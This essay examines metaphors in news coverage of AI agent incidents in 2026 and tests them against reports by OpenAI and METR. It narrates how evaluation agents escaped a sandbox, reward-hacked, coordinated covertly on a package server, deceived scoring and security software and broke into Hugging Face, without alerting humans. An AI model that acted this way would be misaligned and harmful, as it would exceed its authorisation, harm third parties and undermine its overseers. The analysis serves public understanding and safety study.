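# "Rogue agents", "swarms" and "losing control": metaphors in AI risk reporting and their effect on public fear

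## Agents, metaphors and the incidents of 2026

News about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) relies heavily on metaphors. Programs "go rogue", form "swarms" and "escape", and their makers "lose control". Science fiction used this vocabulary for decades. In the summer of 2026, reporters began applying it to real computer break-ins, and a dispute started over whether it informs or misleads readers.

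Take the headline of ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), an Associated Press story of 23 July about the company that makes ChatGPT. A reader who gets no further than the headline could easily assume:

- that the models used to obey and then turned on the people they worked for, as a rogue police officer does;
- that they had a will of their own and acted on it;
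- that they were captives and wanted to get out;
- that people controlled the models before the event and no longer did afterwards;
- that "rogue" was OpenAI's own word;
- that the fault lay with the models and not with whoever set up the test.

Some of this may be true. The assumption that the AI has a will is explicit in the summary line of The Week's *Rogue AI* (2026), "OpenAI technology has a mind of its own". Three news reports attribute the word "rogue" to OpenAI: Reuters' *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing* (2026), Fatimah's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026) for the German broadcaster DW, and Cameron's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (2026) for Scientific American. Yet the word does not occur in the statement that OpenAI (2026) published on 21 July, which says that its models were "hyperfocused" on solving a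 test and went to "extreme lengths". An OpenAI spokesperson may have used the word elsewhere. As for fault, the Associated Press reporters note further down their story that people at OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test.

### What an agent is, and what these agents were doing

All these stories involve a language model, a program that predicts what comes next in a text, piece by piece. A simple chatbot does only that. An AI agent is a program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step and carries it out with tools such as a browser or a command line. Suppose someone asks an agent for the cheapest train to Leeds. The program sends the model the request and a list of available tools. The model returns text specifying an action, such as a web search. The program runs the search and sends the results back to the model, and the process repeats until the model produces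 an answer or the program reaches a limit. Agents are both useful and hard to predict because nobody writes out the steps beforehand.

In Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'*, Loris Degioanni, founder of the security company Sysdig, objects to loose talk of independent machines. He argues that people set the goal and supply the tools and passwords, while the agent decides how to reach the goal. Much of what looks like autonomy, he says, is an agent filling in whatever the instructions left out. That seems right up to a point, but "filling in" stops being a good description when the agent's actions are far enough removed from its instructions.

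Companies run safety evaluations on models before release to learn what the models can do and what safeguards they need. In cybersecurity evaluations, the testers ask the model to attack something, a detail that headlines rarely have room for. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes one common form, the capture-the-flag challenge, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The testers give the model a fictional scenario, tell it that a piece of secret information (the "flag") is on another machine, and ask it to break in and retrieve the flag by any method. Anthropic and OpenAI both ran their tests without the filters that stop ordinary customers from using the models for attacks, because they wanted to measure the most a model could do.

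A sandbox is meant to protect everyone else by keeping a program in a closed computing environment, away from outside systems. Some sandboxes are more closed than others. OpenAI said in its technical report of August 2026 that its sandbox in July blocked the open internet but let agents install software packages through an internal server. The agents got out through a flaw in that server. "Sandbox" is also a metaphor, and a comforting one, taken from the box where small children play.

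Reward hacking, which explains much of what happened, means gaining a high score in training by a route the designers did not intend. In part of a model's training, the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the training process makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, even when it is not what the designers wanted. OpenAI describes a case from its own training runs in which an agent had to rebuild a software library without seeing the original. The agent was supposed to work only by trying inputs and comparing the outputs, but it found a weakness in the setup, reached the original and copied it. The scoring program rewarded the copy, which made similar behaviour more likely later. In another run, an agent had to make a social-media post display a particular time, on a site with no control for setting one. It took administrator rights over its environment and used them to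 change the time.

Both cases can be explained without any wish to defy OpenAI. The fix is not obvious either, because, as the company points out, people sometimes want an agent to take a clever shortcut.

"Going rogue" describes an event and also suggests its cause. A neutral term for the event alone is *unauthorised action*, meaning an act outside what the operator permitted, whatever caused it. Possible causes include reward hacking, a badly configured test and, in principle, a model with aims of its own.

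### Metaphors, frames and human words for machines

The best-known modern account of metaphor is *Metaphors We Live By* (1980), in which the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued that metaphor is an ordinary way of thinking, not just an ornament of speech. People understand one kind of thing, the *target*, in terms of another, the *source*. When English speakers talk of spending, wasting, saving or investing time, time is the target and money is the source. Because money is limited, speakers also come to treat time as a limited resource to budget. A further claim carried over from the source in this way is an *entailment*. Lakoff and Johnson added that a metaphor highlights some aspects of its target and hides others. For example, people who talk of an argument as a battle easily lose sight of how much the two sides cooperate in having it.

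The metaphor "rogue AI" describes a program (the target) as a person who has broken with his group (the source). It implies, among other things, that the program has a will of its own and has abandoned an earlier loyalty. Some features of the source do not carry over to the target. In *‘Going rogue’*, a column for Fortune, Ahmed (2026) jokes that actual rogues skulk in corners and steal phones, which presumably no reader expects of a language model.

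The same image can also carry quite different implications. The security technologist Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, prefers the term "genie behavior". The genie of folk tales grants a wish exactly as worded, to the wisher's regret, so the metaphor directs attention to the wording of the wish. Sean O'Grady of The Independent, quoted in The Week's *Rogue AI* round-up of press opinion, also used a genie, but his was "out of the bottle", an image of something nobody can undo.

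A *frame* is wider than a metaphor. In his article *Framing* (1993), Robert Entman, a scholar of political communication, gave the definition that many later researchers adopted. He wrote that to frame is to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient in a text, so as to promote a particular definition of the problem, an explanation of its cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. Suppose a car hits a cyclist at dusk. One newspaper reports that the cyclist had no lights. Another reports that it was the third collision this year at a junction without a cycle lane. Both reports can be accurate, and neither contains a metaphor, but the first suggests that the cyclist is to blame and the remedy is stricter policing, while the second suggests that the council is to blame and the remedy is a new road layout.

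Writers have the same choice in describing the July break-in. "Rogue models broke free" attributes it to the models, and the natural remedy is stronger containment or a halt to building them. "OpenAI ran an attack test with its filters off and a hole in its sandbox" attributes it to the company, which points to rules for testing, or liability. Both sentences fit the facts OpenAI has published, at least roughly.

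*Anthropomorphic language* gives human traits, thoughts or motives to something that is not human. It overlaps with metaphor, but not all metaphors are anthropomorphic. In CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"*, David Krueger, an AI safety researcher who campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, used both kinds of metaphor. He compared OpenAI's agents to prison inmates whose handcuffs have come off, which is anthropomorphic, and a group of cooperating agents to a colony of bees, which is not.

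Other words are anthropomorphic without clearly being metaphors. Anthropic wrote that one of its models "believed" a public software registry to be part of a simulation. Whether "believed" is a metaphor here depends on whether a program can literally hold beliefs, which philosophers dispute. A reporter could therefore remove every metaphor and still describe a machine in human terms, while avoiding human terms would not rule out metaphors such as "swarm".

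### How the vocabulary spread

The public learned of the main incidents in this order:

- 21 July 2026: OpenAI disclosed that its models, during a cybersecurity evaluation, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.
- 30 July 2026: Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests, with the earliest incidents in April.
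- Shortly after OpenAI's disclosure: Meta revealed that its models had also reached external networks during internal evaluations, according to CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*.
- 4 August 2026: As Cyber Daily reported, AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, announced that agents in its own tests had taken 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations.
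- 24 September 2026: Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, spoke in New York about an OpenAI agent that had entered a Medicare statistics portal on 18 June while researching health spending, as Live Science reported.

News outlets quickly adopted the word "rogue". The Daily Beast combined it with escape and fear in the headline *Rogue AI Escapes Human Control Just Like We Feared*. By 31 July the word needed no explanation. PBS's Anthropic story, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026), mentions OpenAI's "rogue models" in passing. CBS News later wrote of a "swarm" of agents that "busted out" and "stormed" Hugging Face's servers.

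Some people were wary of the word "rogue". Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, the company harmed in the incident, put it in quotation marks when he asked OpenAI on 25 July to release its records. The Indian Express used it in a question in the title of *Did OpenAI's AI agents go 'rogue'?* (2026). Jamie Bartlett rejected it in The Observer. In the extract printed by The Week, he argues that the models had single-mindedly performed the task OpenAI gave them, and had cheated because cheating was the most effective way to do it.

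The word "rogue" covers events that differ a good deal, and a reader who saw only that word could not tell them apart. OpenAI's agents got onto the internet through a previously unknown software flaw. Anthropic's used a connection that the testers had left open by mistake, though they had told the models there was none. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* covers the British tests, in which AISI deliberately turned on internet access and the agents never left their sandboxes. The attempts in those tests failed, and AISI knew of no real-world harm, according to the technical paper that Willison (2026) quotes on his blog.

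### Three questions about a word

People who argue about this vocabulary tend not to separate whether a word is accurate, whether it changes readers' minds, and whether it leads them to support good policy. These questions need different evidence, and their answers may differ. For example, an inaccurate word may not change anyone's mind, while readers may still come to support a bad policy because of an accurate word.

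Incident reports and system logs can be used to check whether the word is accurate, if each of its implications is considered separately. "Broke free" fits OpenAI's agents, which did get past the controls around them, but not the agents in the British tests. It is harder to establish whether a model had a goal of its own. Anthropic found no evidence of one in its three incidents, but it was judging its own product and was still arranging for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, to review the transcripts.

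To find out whether the word "rogue" changes what readers believe, researchers have to give comparable groups of people different wordings of the same event and measure the difference. Reading more headlines will not settle the question, because a reader may take "rogue" as lightly as a report that the markets panicked, or may come away convinced that a machine has rebelled. A survey that finds widespread fear of AI is not enough by itself either, because the break-ins might frighten people in any wording.

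Language about AI incidents can imply more danger or machine agency than the record supports, or less. Ahmed worries about overstatement. He writes that if the public believes agents act autonomously, human responsibility for building them "dissipates". John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told ABC News that investors hear OpenAI's talk of dangerous models as talk of powerful ones. But Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety company Apollo Research, told CBS News that the Hugging Face attack was "clear evidence" that the world does not yet know how to build such systems safely. If he is right, bland wording does harm too, so calm phrases need the same checking as alarming ones. Anthropic, for example, called its three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the fault lay more in the software and procedures around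 the models than in the models' own conduct. But in the most serious of them, its model recognised that the target was a real company's system and carried on with the attack.

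## The attack on Hugging Face, and whether "swarm" describes it

The break-in at Hugging Face has an unusually full public record, which makes it a good case for checking a metaphor against events. Two long reports came out on 26 August 2026, one from OpenAI and one from METR. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the work of two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices working with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged and transcripts of about 1,300 agent runs. The transcripts include the *chain of thought*, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. OpenAI chose the dates that the investigators could examine and had the right to cut confidential material. The investigators wrote that OpenAI removed nothing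 important to their conclusions, apart from cuts they point out in the text.

### What the agents were doing

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent gets a piece of software with a known flaw and must use that flaw, and no other, to fetch a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, some with enough compute to run for days, and meant each one to work alone.

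Some of the tasks are impossible because the flaw, though real, gives an attacker no way to reach the flag. ExploitGym's developers did not intend this, and they estimate that it affects 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

Agents stuck on an impossible task looked for other ways to get a passing score. One of the few services they could reach was the shared server from which they installed software packages. On 8 July an agent called PHASEONE10841 found that it could create folders there and that other agents could read the folder names. It created a folder whose name was a request for ideas. Within a few hours more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages this way, and by 13 July about 1,200 agents had used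 the server as a message board.

They had also worked out, within hours, how to calculate the flag for any task. But ExploitGym's published paper had led them to expect that a grader would read their transcripts and fail any agent that got the flag by the wrong route, so hundreds of agents spent days working on ways to get past that check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never installed such a check, and an agent could have got full marks by submitting the calculated flag.

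The agents went to Hugging Face to look for clues about the scoring program. On 10 July one agent found Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed on the internet, and posted them to the board. Early the next morning the same agent uploaded a doctored dataset that made a Hugging Face server disclose private files. That afternoon another agent got a server to run its commands. According to OpenAI, agents eventually ran code on 41 of the "workers" that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories.

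METR counted about 700 agents in the attack. OpenAI gave no figure of its own but said METR's was accurate, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*.

The agents wanted a better score, and the data on Hugging Face's servers was only a means to it. OpenAI wrote that they were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, but METR's investigators think that learning how the scoring program worked mattered more. The investigators had an AI model sort the reasons in the chains of thought of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found an interest in the scoring program in 97 of them, and an interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89. When it had to pick one main reason, it picked the scoring program for about 60 agents and solutions or records for about 30. The investigators had no time to check this sorting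 closely, and they note that the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

### When it happened, and when people noticed

The table follows the two reports. All dates are in 2026.

| Date | What agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Left the first messages for one another on the package server | |
| About 26 May | Used a flaw in the server to reach the internet | An internal OpenAI team saw some of the messages and the internet access |
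| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over the server | After an alert, on-call staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that there was no need to stop the run |
| 4–6 July | Sent so much traffic that the server went down | Staff found the intrusion and rebuilt the server, which erased the messages |
| 7–8 July | Started a new board on the rebuilt server | OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July |
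| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced a break-in; OpenAI got in touch as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | Gained administrator rights in part of OpenAI's own systems | Another alert went off at OpenAI |
| 20–21 July | | OpenAI connected the two cases, stopped the evaluation, told Hugging Face and went public |

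OpenAI's staff therefore saw parts of the problem three times before the break-in. The company wrote that the leaders responsible for incident response did not realize the board existed or understand the significance of the messages. OpenAI found out nine days after the break-in began, because of an alert about its own systems.

The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson writes in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* that the attacks on Hugging Face ran from May to late July, but the primary reports support neither date. Agents did use leaked Hugging Face credentials in May and set up a repository there, but OpenAI has no evidence connecting this to the July break-in. The activity after 13 July targeted OpenAI's own systems.

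OpenAI and METR also give different times for the start of the July board, 16:01 UTC on 8 July and about 23:00 respectively. They are probably timing different events, since in METR's account the agent discovered that it could create folders about seven hours before it posted anything for others to read. METR also writes in one place that the tests started on 8 July, but its own transcripts begin on the evening of the 7th, which fits OpenAI's date. The times for the main steps of the break-in match to within about ten minutes, but this is not fully independent confirmation, because METR took some of the technical detail from OpenAI's and Hugging Face's timelines.

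### Where "swarm" comes from

"Swarm" is an old word for a group of bees. When a honeybee colony outgrows its nest, the old queen leaves with thousands of workers, and they cluster on a branch while scouts look for a new home. Scouts dance to advertise the sites they have found, other scouts check those sites, and the cluster flies off once enough scouts have gathered at one of them. A swarm of bees can therefore reach a decision without the queen or any other commander. It is also fairly docile because it has no nest to defend. English speakers use the same word for locusts, where it suggests ruined crops and no decision-making.

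Computer scientists borrowed the idea of a leaderless group. Gerardo Beni and Jing Wang introduced the term "swarm intelligence" in 1989 for collections of simple robots that produce orderly behaviour without central control. In particle swarm optimisation, a method that James Kennedy and Russell Eberhart published in 1995, the "particles" are trial solutions to a numerical problem. At each step, every particle changes course, partly towards the best point it has found and partly towards the best point any of them has found, so a good point found by one particle can draw in all the others.

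Military engineers adopted the word "swarm" for groups of drones. In a 2016 test, the US Department of Defense released 103 small drones from three fighter jets over California and called them a swarm because they adjusted to one another instead of following separate flight plans. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, mentions an earlier fictional swarm, the AI-powered particles that are the main villain of Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002).

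Software companies made "swarm" a selling point. In 2024 OpenAI released an experimental toolkit called Swarm, for programs in which one agent hands a conversation over to another. In January 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI advertised an "Agent Swarm" in which a model starts up to 100 sub-agents and divides a job among them. Newport explains that programmers build such systems because an agent's prompt grows as it works and eventually confuses the model. If the main agent hands each step to a new sub-agent, its own prompt stays short. A swarm in this sense has a main agent that creates the other members and collects their results, which is nearly the opposite of how the bees work.

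The word "swarm" already had several meanings when reporters applied it to the July attack. The incident began with "a swarm of AI agents cheating on a cyber test", according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), and the Washington Examiner also used the word. METR's investigators put it in quotation marks when describing the agents spreading through Hugging Face's systems. The word also appears in one agent's chain of thought, which begins "Wow huge distributed agent swarm". The usual term in OpenAI's technical report is "agent collective".

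### Testing "swarm" against the record

A reader who associates "swarm" with insects could reasonably infer that there were very many agents, that nobody led them, that they had a single purpose and that they were hard to stop. There were very many agents, but it is mostly false that nobody led them. Whether they had a single purpose and whether they were hard to stop depend on which days one looks at.

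The attack involved enough agents to call them a swarm. Seven hundred programs ran separately, though about 95 per cent of them were copies of one research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use. One could also describe the event as one model running 700 times. That would help explain why the agents understood each other's cryptic messages at once, but it would hide that they did different jobs. Unlike an ant or one of Beni and Wang's robots, a single agent here could do skilled work. One agent, working alone, found the credentials and devised the first attack on Hugging Face's servers.

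The insect comparison fails on leadership, because some agents coordinated the work of others, as people might in a large volunteer project. Bees have nothing like this. The agent that started the board soon met another with the same task and far more budget left, and sent it a file of notes. This successor then issued hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents METR picked at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to it. Some of the agents it gave work to passed jobs on to others, and some acted as recruiters. During the attack on Hugging Face, other coordinators took over, with handles such as JAN183411 and LILY, and sorted agents into separate "lanes". METR identified eleven important coordinators of the attack. Nobody had appointed any of the coordinators, and none had overall command.

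The agents shared an obstacle rather than a single purpose, since each had its own task. Until 10 July they spread their efforts over several projects. One group tried to swap the target software for an easier version, while others worked on faking the record of their own actions or getting information out of the scoring program. After the find on the morning of 11 July, the agents on the board behaved much like Kennedy and Eberhart's particles, and the share taking part in the attack rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent. Even that afternoon, about 40 per cent of the messages were about something other than the attack, by METR's estimate.

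Whether "swarm" fits also depends on which agents count as members. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started, more than 90 per cent joined in. The share was a little under 60 per cent among all agents that used the board between 8 and 13 July. It was a few per cent at most among all the agents OpenAI launched, because the great majority never posted on the board.

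A few agents on the board held back. One inferred that another agent was uploading malicious datasets and concluded that it should stay away. A second could have deleted or restarted Hugging Face's machines and did not, though it kept exploring with stolen credentials. A third asked the board whether it could email a researcher for access to some data, and dropped the idea when a fourth vetoed it as social engineering. These cases were rare. METR found that agents often noted in their chains of thought that the attack was out of scope, but that this seldom changed what they did. Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none did.

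The agents were not especially hard to stop. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of them stopped running at the same moment, and by early that morning all eleven main coordinators had stopped too. METR does not know why, and guesses that some outside process killed them. The attack lost most of its force. When Hugging Face cancelled the stolen credentials the next day, some of the remaining agents recorded that their access no longer worked and that they would wait.

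Preventing a repeat was hard. OpenAI wiped the server on 6 July, and agents had a new board on it two days later. OpenAI's explanation is that it had trained the research model during the weeks when the earlier boards existed, and that the training had rewarded this kind of makeshift communication. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found key material that earlier agents had left on the server and used it to regain administrator rights. "Hard to stop" is therefore a reasonable description of the behaviour, though a poor one of the agents.

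The transcripts METR studied often ran to millions of words or word fragments each, too long for a person to read, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They found that these agents tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. They warn that the summaries may exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the activity was, and this caution applies to everything METR wrote about coordination. The counts of agents and messages are fairly reliable, more so than the impression of a well-run organisation.

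"Collective" is a calmer word than "swarm", but OpenAI's claim that the collective "successfully completed its objectives" also needs checking. The claim is correct if the objective was to get into Hugging Face's systems, but not if it was to cheat the test. METR found that by 13 July the agents had not discovered a general way past the scoring program.

### "Civilisation" and "conspiracy"

Dwarkesh Patel, whose podcast has a large following in Silicon Valley, retold the two reports in an essay titled *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*. In a passage that Newport quotes, Patel writes that three "secret AI civilizations" arose one after another at OpenAI over three months, each from "the predecessor's ashes". He writes that the third took over "part of OpenAI itself" while people remained "more or less in the dark about the scope of the conspiracy".

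Much of this is accurate. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents exchanged messages on one installation of the package server from May, on a second from 17 June and on the rebuilt one from 8 July, which is presumably how Patel counts three. Three months is too long, since the first message came ten weeks before the shutdown, unless one starts from a stray file of 20 April. The agents did have administrator control over a cluster of OpenAI's computers, though "taking over part of OpenAI" is a dramatic way to describe it. Patel is also right that OpenAI's staff were "in the dark" about the scope of the message board, although they had seen it more than once.

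Calling a sequence of message boards a "civilisation" suggests a society that has a division of labour and rules, hands down knowledge, and outlasts its members. METR's report contains some evidence for each of these except the last. Agents adopted the commands HOLD and VETO to stop others from interfering with shared resources. One agent set up a personal mailbox because the main list had grown too long, and others copied it. On 13 July, several agents began to sign messages cryptographically after one had mistakenly posted under another's name. Agents also made a few trades, in which two agents agreed to run the same protective program for each other.

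However, the July board was about five days old when the period METR examined ended, and almost everything on it concerned cheating in one test. Agents ran only until the budget OpenAI gave them ran out, and new ones appeared only when OpenAI launched them. The rules could be weak. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan, and went ahead when none did. OpenAI had erased the June board's messages, so what carried over to the July board was mainly a habit the model had learned in training. The agents seem more like a very large group of students pooling ways to cheat in an exam than like Rome.

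"Conspiracy" is more accurate in one respect. It implies that several parties agree to do something wrong and keep it secret from those who would object. The trade press used the milder "colluded", as in SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*. The agents indisputably worked together on something they had no permission to do, and in many chains of thought they wrote explicitly that it was not allowed.

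The secrecy is more doubtful. METR found that agents constantly worked on ways to deceive software, including the scoring program and the automatic security checks at Hugging Face and OpenAI. At least 96 transcripts contain tests in which an agent made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. Reasoning about how to hide from people was rare and weak. The clearest examples are a few changes that agents submitted to Hugging Face with bland, false descriptions. OpenAI likewise found little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers. The agents discussed the cheating openly in their chains of thought and made no effort to disguise them. METR adds that its searches could have missed stronger cases. On present evidence, the deception was aimed mainly at software, so "conspiracy" is misleading if readers take it to mean a plot against human overseers.

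### Two objections

Olson thinks that Patel's essay is science fiction and that it excuses OpenAI. "The danger is real, but the failures were human," she writes. She objects that Patel speculates about the frustration that agents "felt", calls some of them "brave comrades", treats the end of a run as a "death" and compares two agents to Philip II of Macedon and Alexander the Great. She points out that neither report uses the word "civilizations" and that nothing in the evidence requires the agents to feel loyalty or fear death. OpenAI's own explanation was reward hacking, extreme persistence and unauthorised communication. The company had spotted warning signs months earlier and failed to act on them.

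Olson borrows the term "unspeak" from the critic Steven Poole, for words that slip an unargued claim into a description. "Civilization" leads readers to imagine motives and a society before anyone has established that either exists. She makes the same criticism of a reassuring word, writing that calling AI companies "labs" makes people forget that they are businesses about to raise billions of dollars.

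The record supports her on the warning signs, but it supports some of her details less well. Her opening sentence says that agents "deceived their human overseers", which goes further than METR's findings and is the sort of language she objects to. She also cites a quotation from Patel's essay, "Emotional check… gut says… sacrifice", as an example of reading human drama into logs. In the longer version that METR printed, the "gut" feeling is against throwing away the remaining budget, and a calculation of the "rational expected aggregate" favours sacrifice. The shortened quotation therefore reverses the role of the gut feeling. None of this shows that the agent had a gut feeling, but Patel did not invent the "sacrifice". Agents did run experiments that were likely to wreck their own tasks so that others could learn from the result, and the messages in which they were asked to do so contain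 the words "SACRIFICE" and "permadeath".

Newport objected first to the word "swarm". He wrote that it sounds scarier than a single attacker but describes a mundane way of managing prompts, in which a main loop starts secondary ones. This is a fair account of the products sold under that name, but it is wrong about the July attack, as several readers told him in the comments. On 1 September he added a correction saying that OpenAI had been running many hundreds of independent loops with little or no hierarchy of the usual kind. Newport knows the technology well, but the commercial meaning of "swarm" still led him to understate what had happened.

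His second objection is better. A chain of thought does not necessarily show how a model arrived at its output, and models trained on stories about AI running amok tend to produce text in that style. He thinks it "borders on research malpractice" to pick out alarming snippets and imply a unified, sentient being with malicious intent. Neither OpenAI nor METR claimed that the agents were sentient. Still, Newport's objection weakens any conclusion drawn from what the agents wrote about themselves, including much of METR's account of their motives. It does not affect findings about their actions, such as how many attacked Hugging Face or the chain of assignments.

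Agents that had already calculated the flag kept working for days to disguise where it came from. That is hard to explain unless they expected, in some functional sense, a check on how they got it. One of Newport's readers makes a similar argument in the comments. Saying that the agents "believed" in the check implies that they would not have done many of the things they did without this belief. Experimenters could test that by telling new agents that no such check exists.

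### The case for Patel's telling

Patel answered his critics in an addendum, which Olson quotes. He sees no value in refusing to use "the language of intention, motivation and collaboration" for behaviour that is hard to make sense of without it. Olson takes this to mean that personifying AI is fine because it makes things easier to understand. That seems a little unfair, because Patel claims that a description without those concepts would leave something out.

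OpenAI's own summary of the incident shows what he could have in mind. According to it, the models "communicated through unauthorized channels", exploited vulnerabilities in shared infrastructure, gained internet access and got into third-party systems. This is accurate, but it would equally fit three programs leaving each other notes. It omits that hundreds of programs which OpenAI meant to keep apart had found each other, divided up the work and taken instructions from coordinators that no one had appointed.

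METR's investigators also concluded that, by coordinating on the board, the agents reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran. For example, an agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it can never observe how the scoring program treats that answer. With the board, an agent about to finish could leave behind a small program that reported to the others once scoring began. Repeated attempts eventually gave them the beginning of the command that starts the scoring program. One of the investigators, in a personal post for the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the whole affair "absolutely wild", which suggests that they saw it as more than a prompt-management technique.

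OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and it thinks the habit of collaborating spread from an official collaboration tool to whatever channel was available. Some of Newport's readers conclude that the result was unsurprising. Another reader replies that delegating to one's own sub-agents differs from organising hundreds of agents that have separate tasks and no manager, and that nobody could be sure beforehand that models could do this. The second view looks stronger, since OpenAI designed the tests assuming that the agents would stay isolated.

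The best argument for Patel is that any account should mention the coordination near the top, and cautious wording tends to bury it. That argument justifies words like "collaborated", "assigned" and "recruited", which METR's investigators used throughout. It gives much weaker support for "civilisation" and none for the talk of brave comrades. A sentence such as "about 700 agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another divided up the work of attacking another company" includes the startling part and names the company whose safeguards failed.

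### What the record can settle

The implication that the agents had no leader could be tested only because METR had the messages and could trace which agents gave work to which. From the July press statements alone, "swarm" would have looked like a reasonable guess on that point. A case report this detailed can show that something a word implies is false of one event, but not that the word is wrong for the next, in which the agents might have no coordinators or only one.

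It also cannot show that any reader drew the false inference. A beekeeper, an air force officer and a programmer who pays for an agent product may each understand "swarm" differently, and a person skimming the news may take it to mean only "a lot of them". The list of implications tested above came from thinking about insects, not from asking readers. Newport writes that accounts like Patel's are causing "fresh waves of anxiety". Olson writes that words like "conspiring" make it easy to forget OpenAI's failures. Patel thinks that the language of intention helps people to understand. All three are claims about how readers respond, but none of the three writers measured this. The 1,300 transcripts contain no evidence of how people respond, because the only readers in them are other agents.

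## What "rogue" claims about a machine

"Rogue" began as slang for a beggar. Michael Quinion, in *Rogue*, a note on his English etymology website, traces it to sixteenth-century thieves' cant, and probably to *roger*, a beggar who pretended to be a poor university student. It soon came to mean any dishonest man.

People began calling some elephants rogues in the nineteenth century. *Trump* (2018), Merriam-Webster's note on the word, quotes an 1835 London newspaper that defined a rogue elephant as either a large male that had lost a contest for mastery of the herd or a female that had wandered off to look for her calf. Neither had broken a rule. People called them rogues because they lived apart from the herd, and feared them because a lone elephant can be savage.

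Peter Baring, the chairman of Barings Bank, called Nick Leeson a rogue trader after Leeson's hidden losses ruined the bank in 1995. Nicholas Bagnall noted in his Independent column *Rogue* that Baring meant "rogue" as in "rogue elephant". Leeson had left the herd, and there was no suggestion, "heaven forbid", that the other elephants behaved like him.

Others doubted that the banks were innocent. The law professor Kimberly Krawiec, in *The Return of the Rogue* (2009), examined several such cases, chiefly that of Jérôme Kerviel, a junior trader who lost the French bank Société Générale more than $7 billion on unauthorised trades. She argues that each bank had decided to ignore numerous warning signs, often because the people responsible for assessing the risk wanted the profits. The blogger Barry Ritholtz went further, saying that there are no rogue traders, "only rogue banks". The South China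 Morning Post quoted him, but its columnist thought he was exaggerating, since traders are responsible for their actions too.

In July 1975 Senator Frank Church, who was leading an inquiry into American intelligence agencies, called the CIA a "rogue elephant" because he believed it had run covert operations without proper presidential authority. He later took this back. According to Today in Civil Liberties History's *Senator Church Calls CIA “Rogue Elephant”*, the president at the time had known about most of the operations and authorised many of them.

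Unlike rogue elephants, the US State Department's "rogue states" had a hostile aim. Madeleine Albright, the secretary of state, said their "sole purpose was destroying the system" (The Japan Times, 2000). Wyn Bowen (2000), in *Rogue States*, an article for the think tank Chatham House, called the phrase a "label of stigmatisation" and doubted that it had ever been useful for analysis. The department replaced it with "states of concern" in June 2000. American Foreign Relations' *Rogue states and states of concern* reproduces the briefing at which reporters pressed the spokesman, Richard Boucher, on the difference. He replied that the department tried to deal with each country "on its behavior, on its actions, on its merits", which would also be a reasonable way to deal with AI agents.

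### The word in AI safety research

Researchers wrote about "rogue AI" well before the summer of 2026, and they meant something much worse than a break-in. In 2023 Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern neural-network research, defined a potentially rogue AI in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* as an autonomous system that could behave in ways "catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans". His definition does not mention disobedience or malice. His simplest example is a system built to destroy humanity, which would be doing what its maker wanted.

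Bengio's other route to catastrophe is a misunderstanding. In his example, somebody asks an AI to fix climate change, and it designs a virus that kills much of the population because the instructions did not make clear what counted as harm. He compares this to how corporations told to maximise profit within the law find loopholes. He also says that an AI's "own goals" may be steps towards goals that people gave it, which is broader than the phrase's usual meaning.

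The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #8* summarised Bengio's concern as the possibility that advanced agents "could pursue goals in conflict with human values". This is closer to the everyday sense of "rogue" because it focuses on a conflict between machines and people, whereas Bengio's definition focuses on the scale of the harm.

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the centre, and two colleagues use "rogue AIs" to name one of four causes of danger. The others are malicious use, AI races and organisational risks, meaning accidents that arise from poor safety practice. Rogue AIs are the "internal" cause, and one mechanism behind them is proxy gaming, in which a system pursues a measurable stand-in for what its designers want, as in reward hacking.

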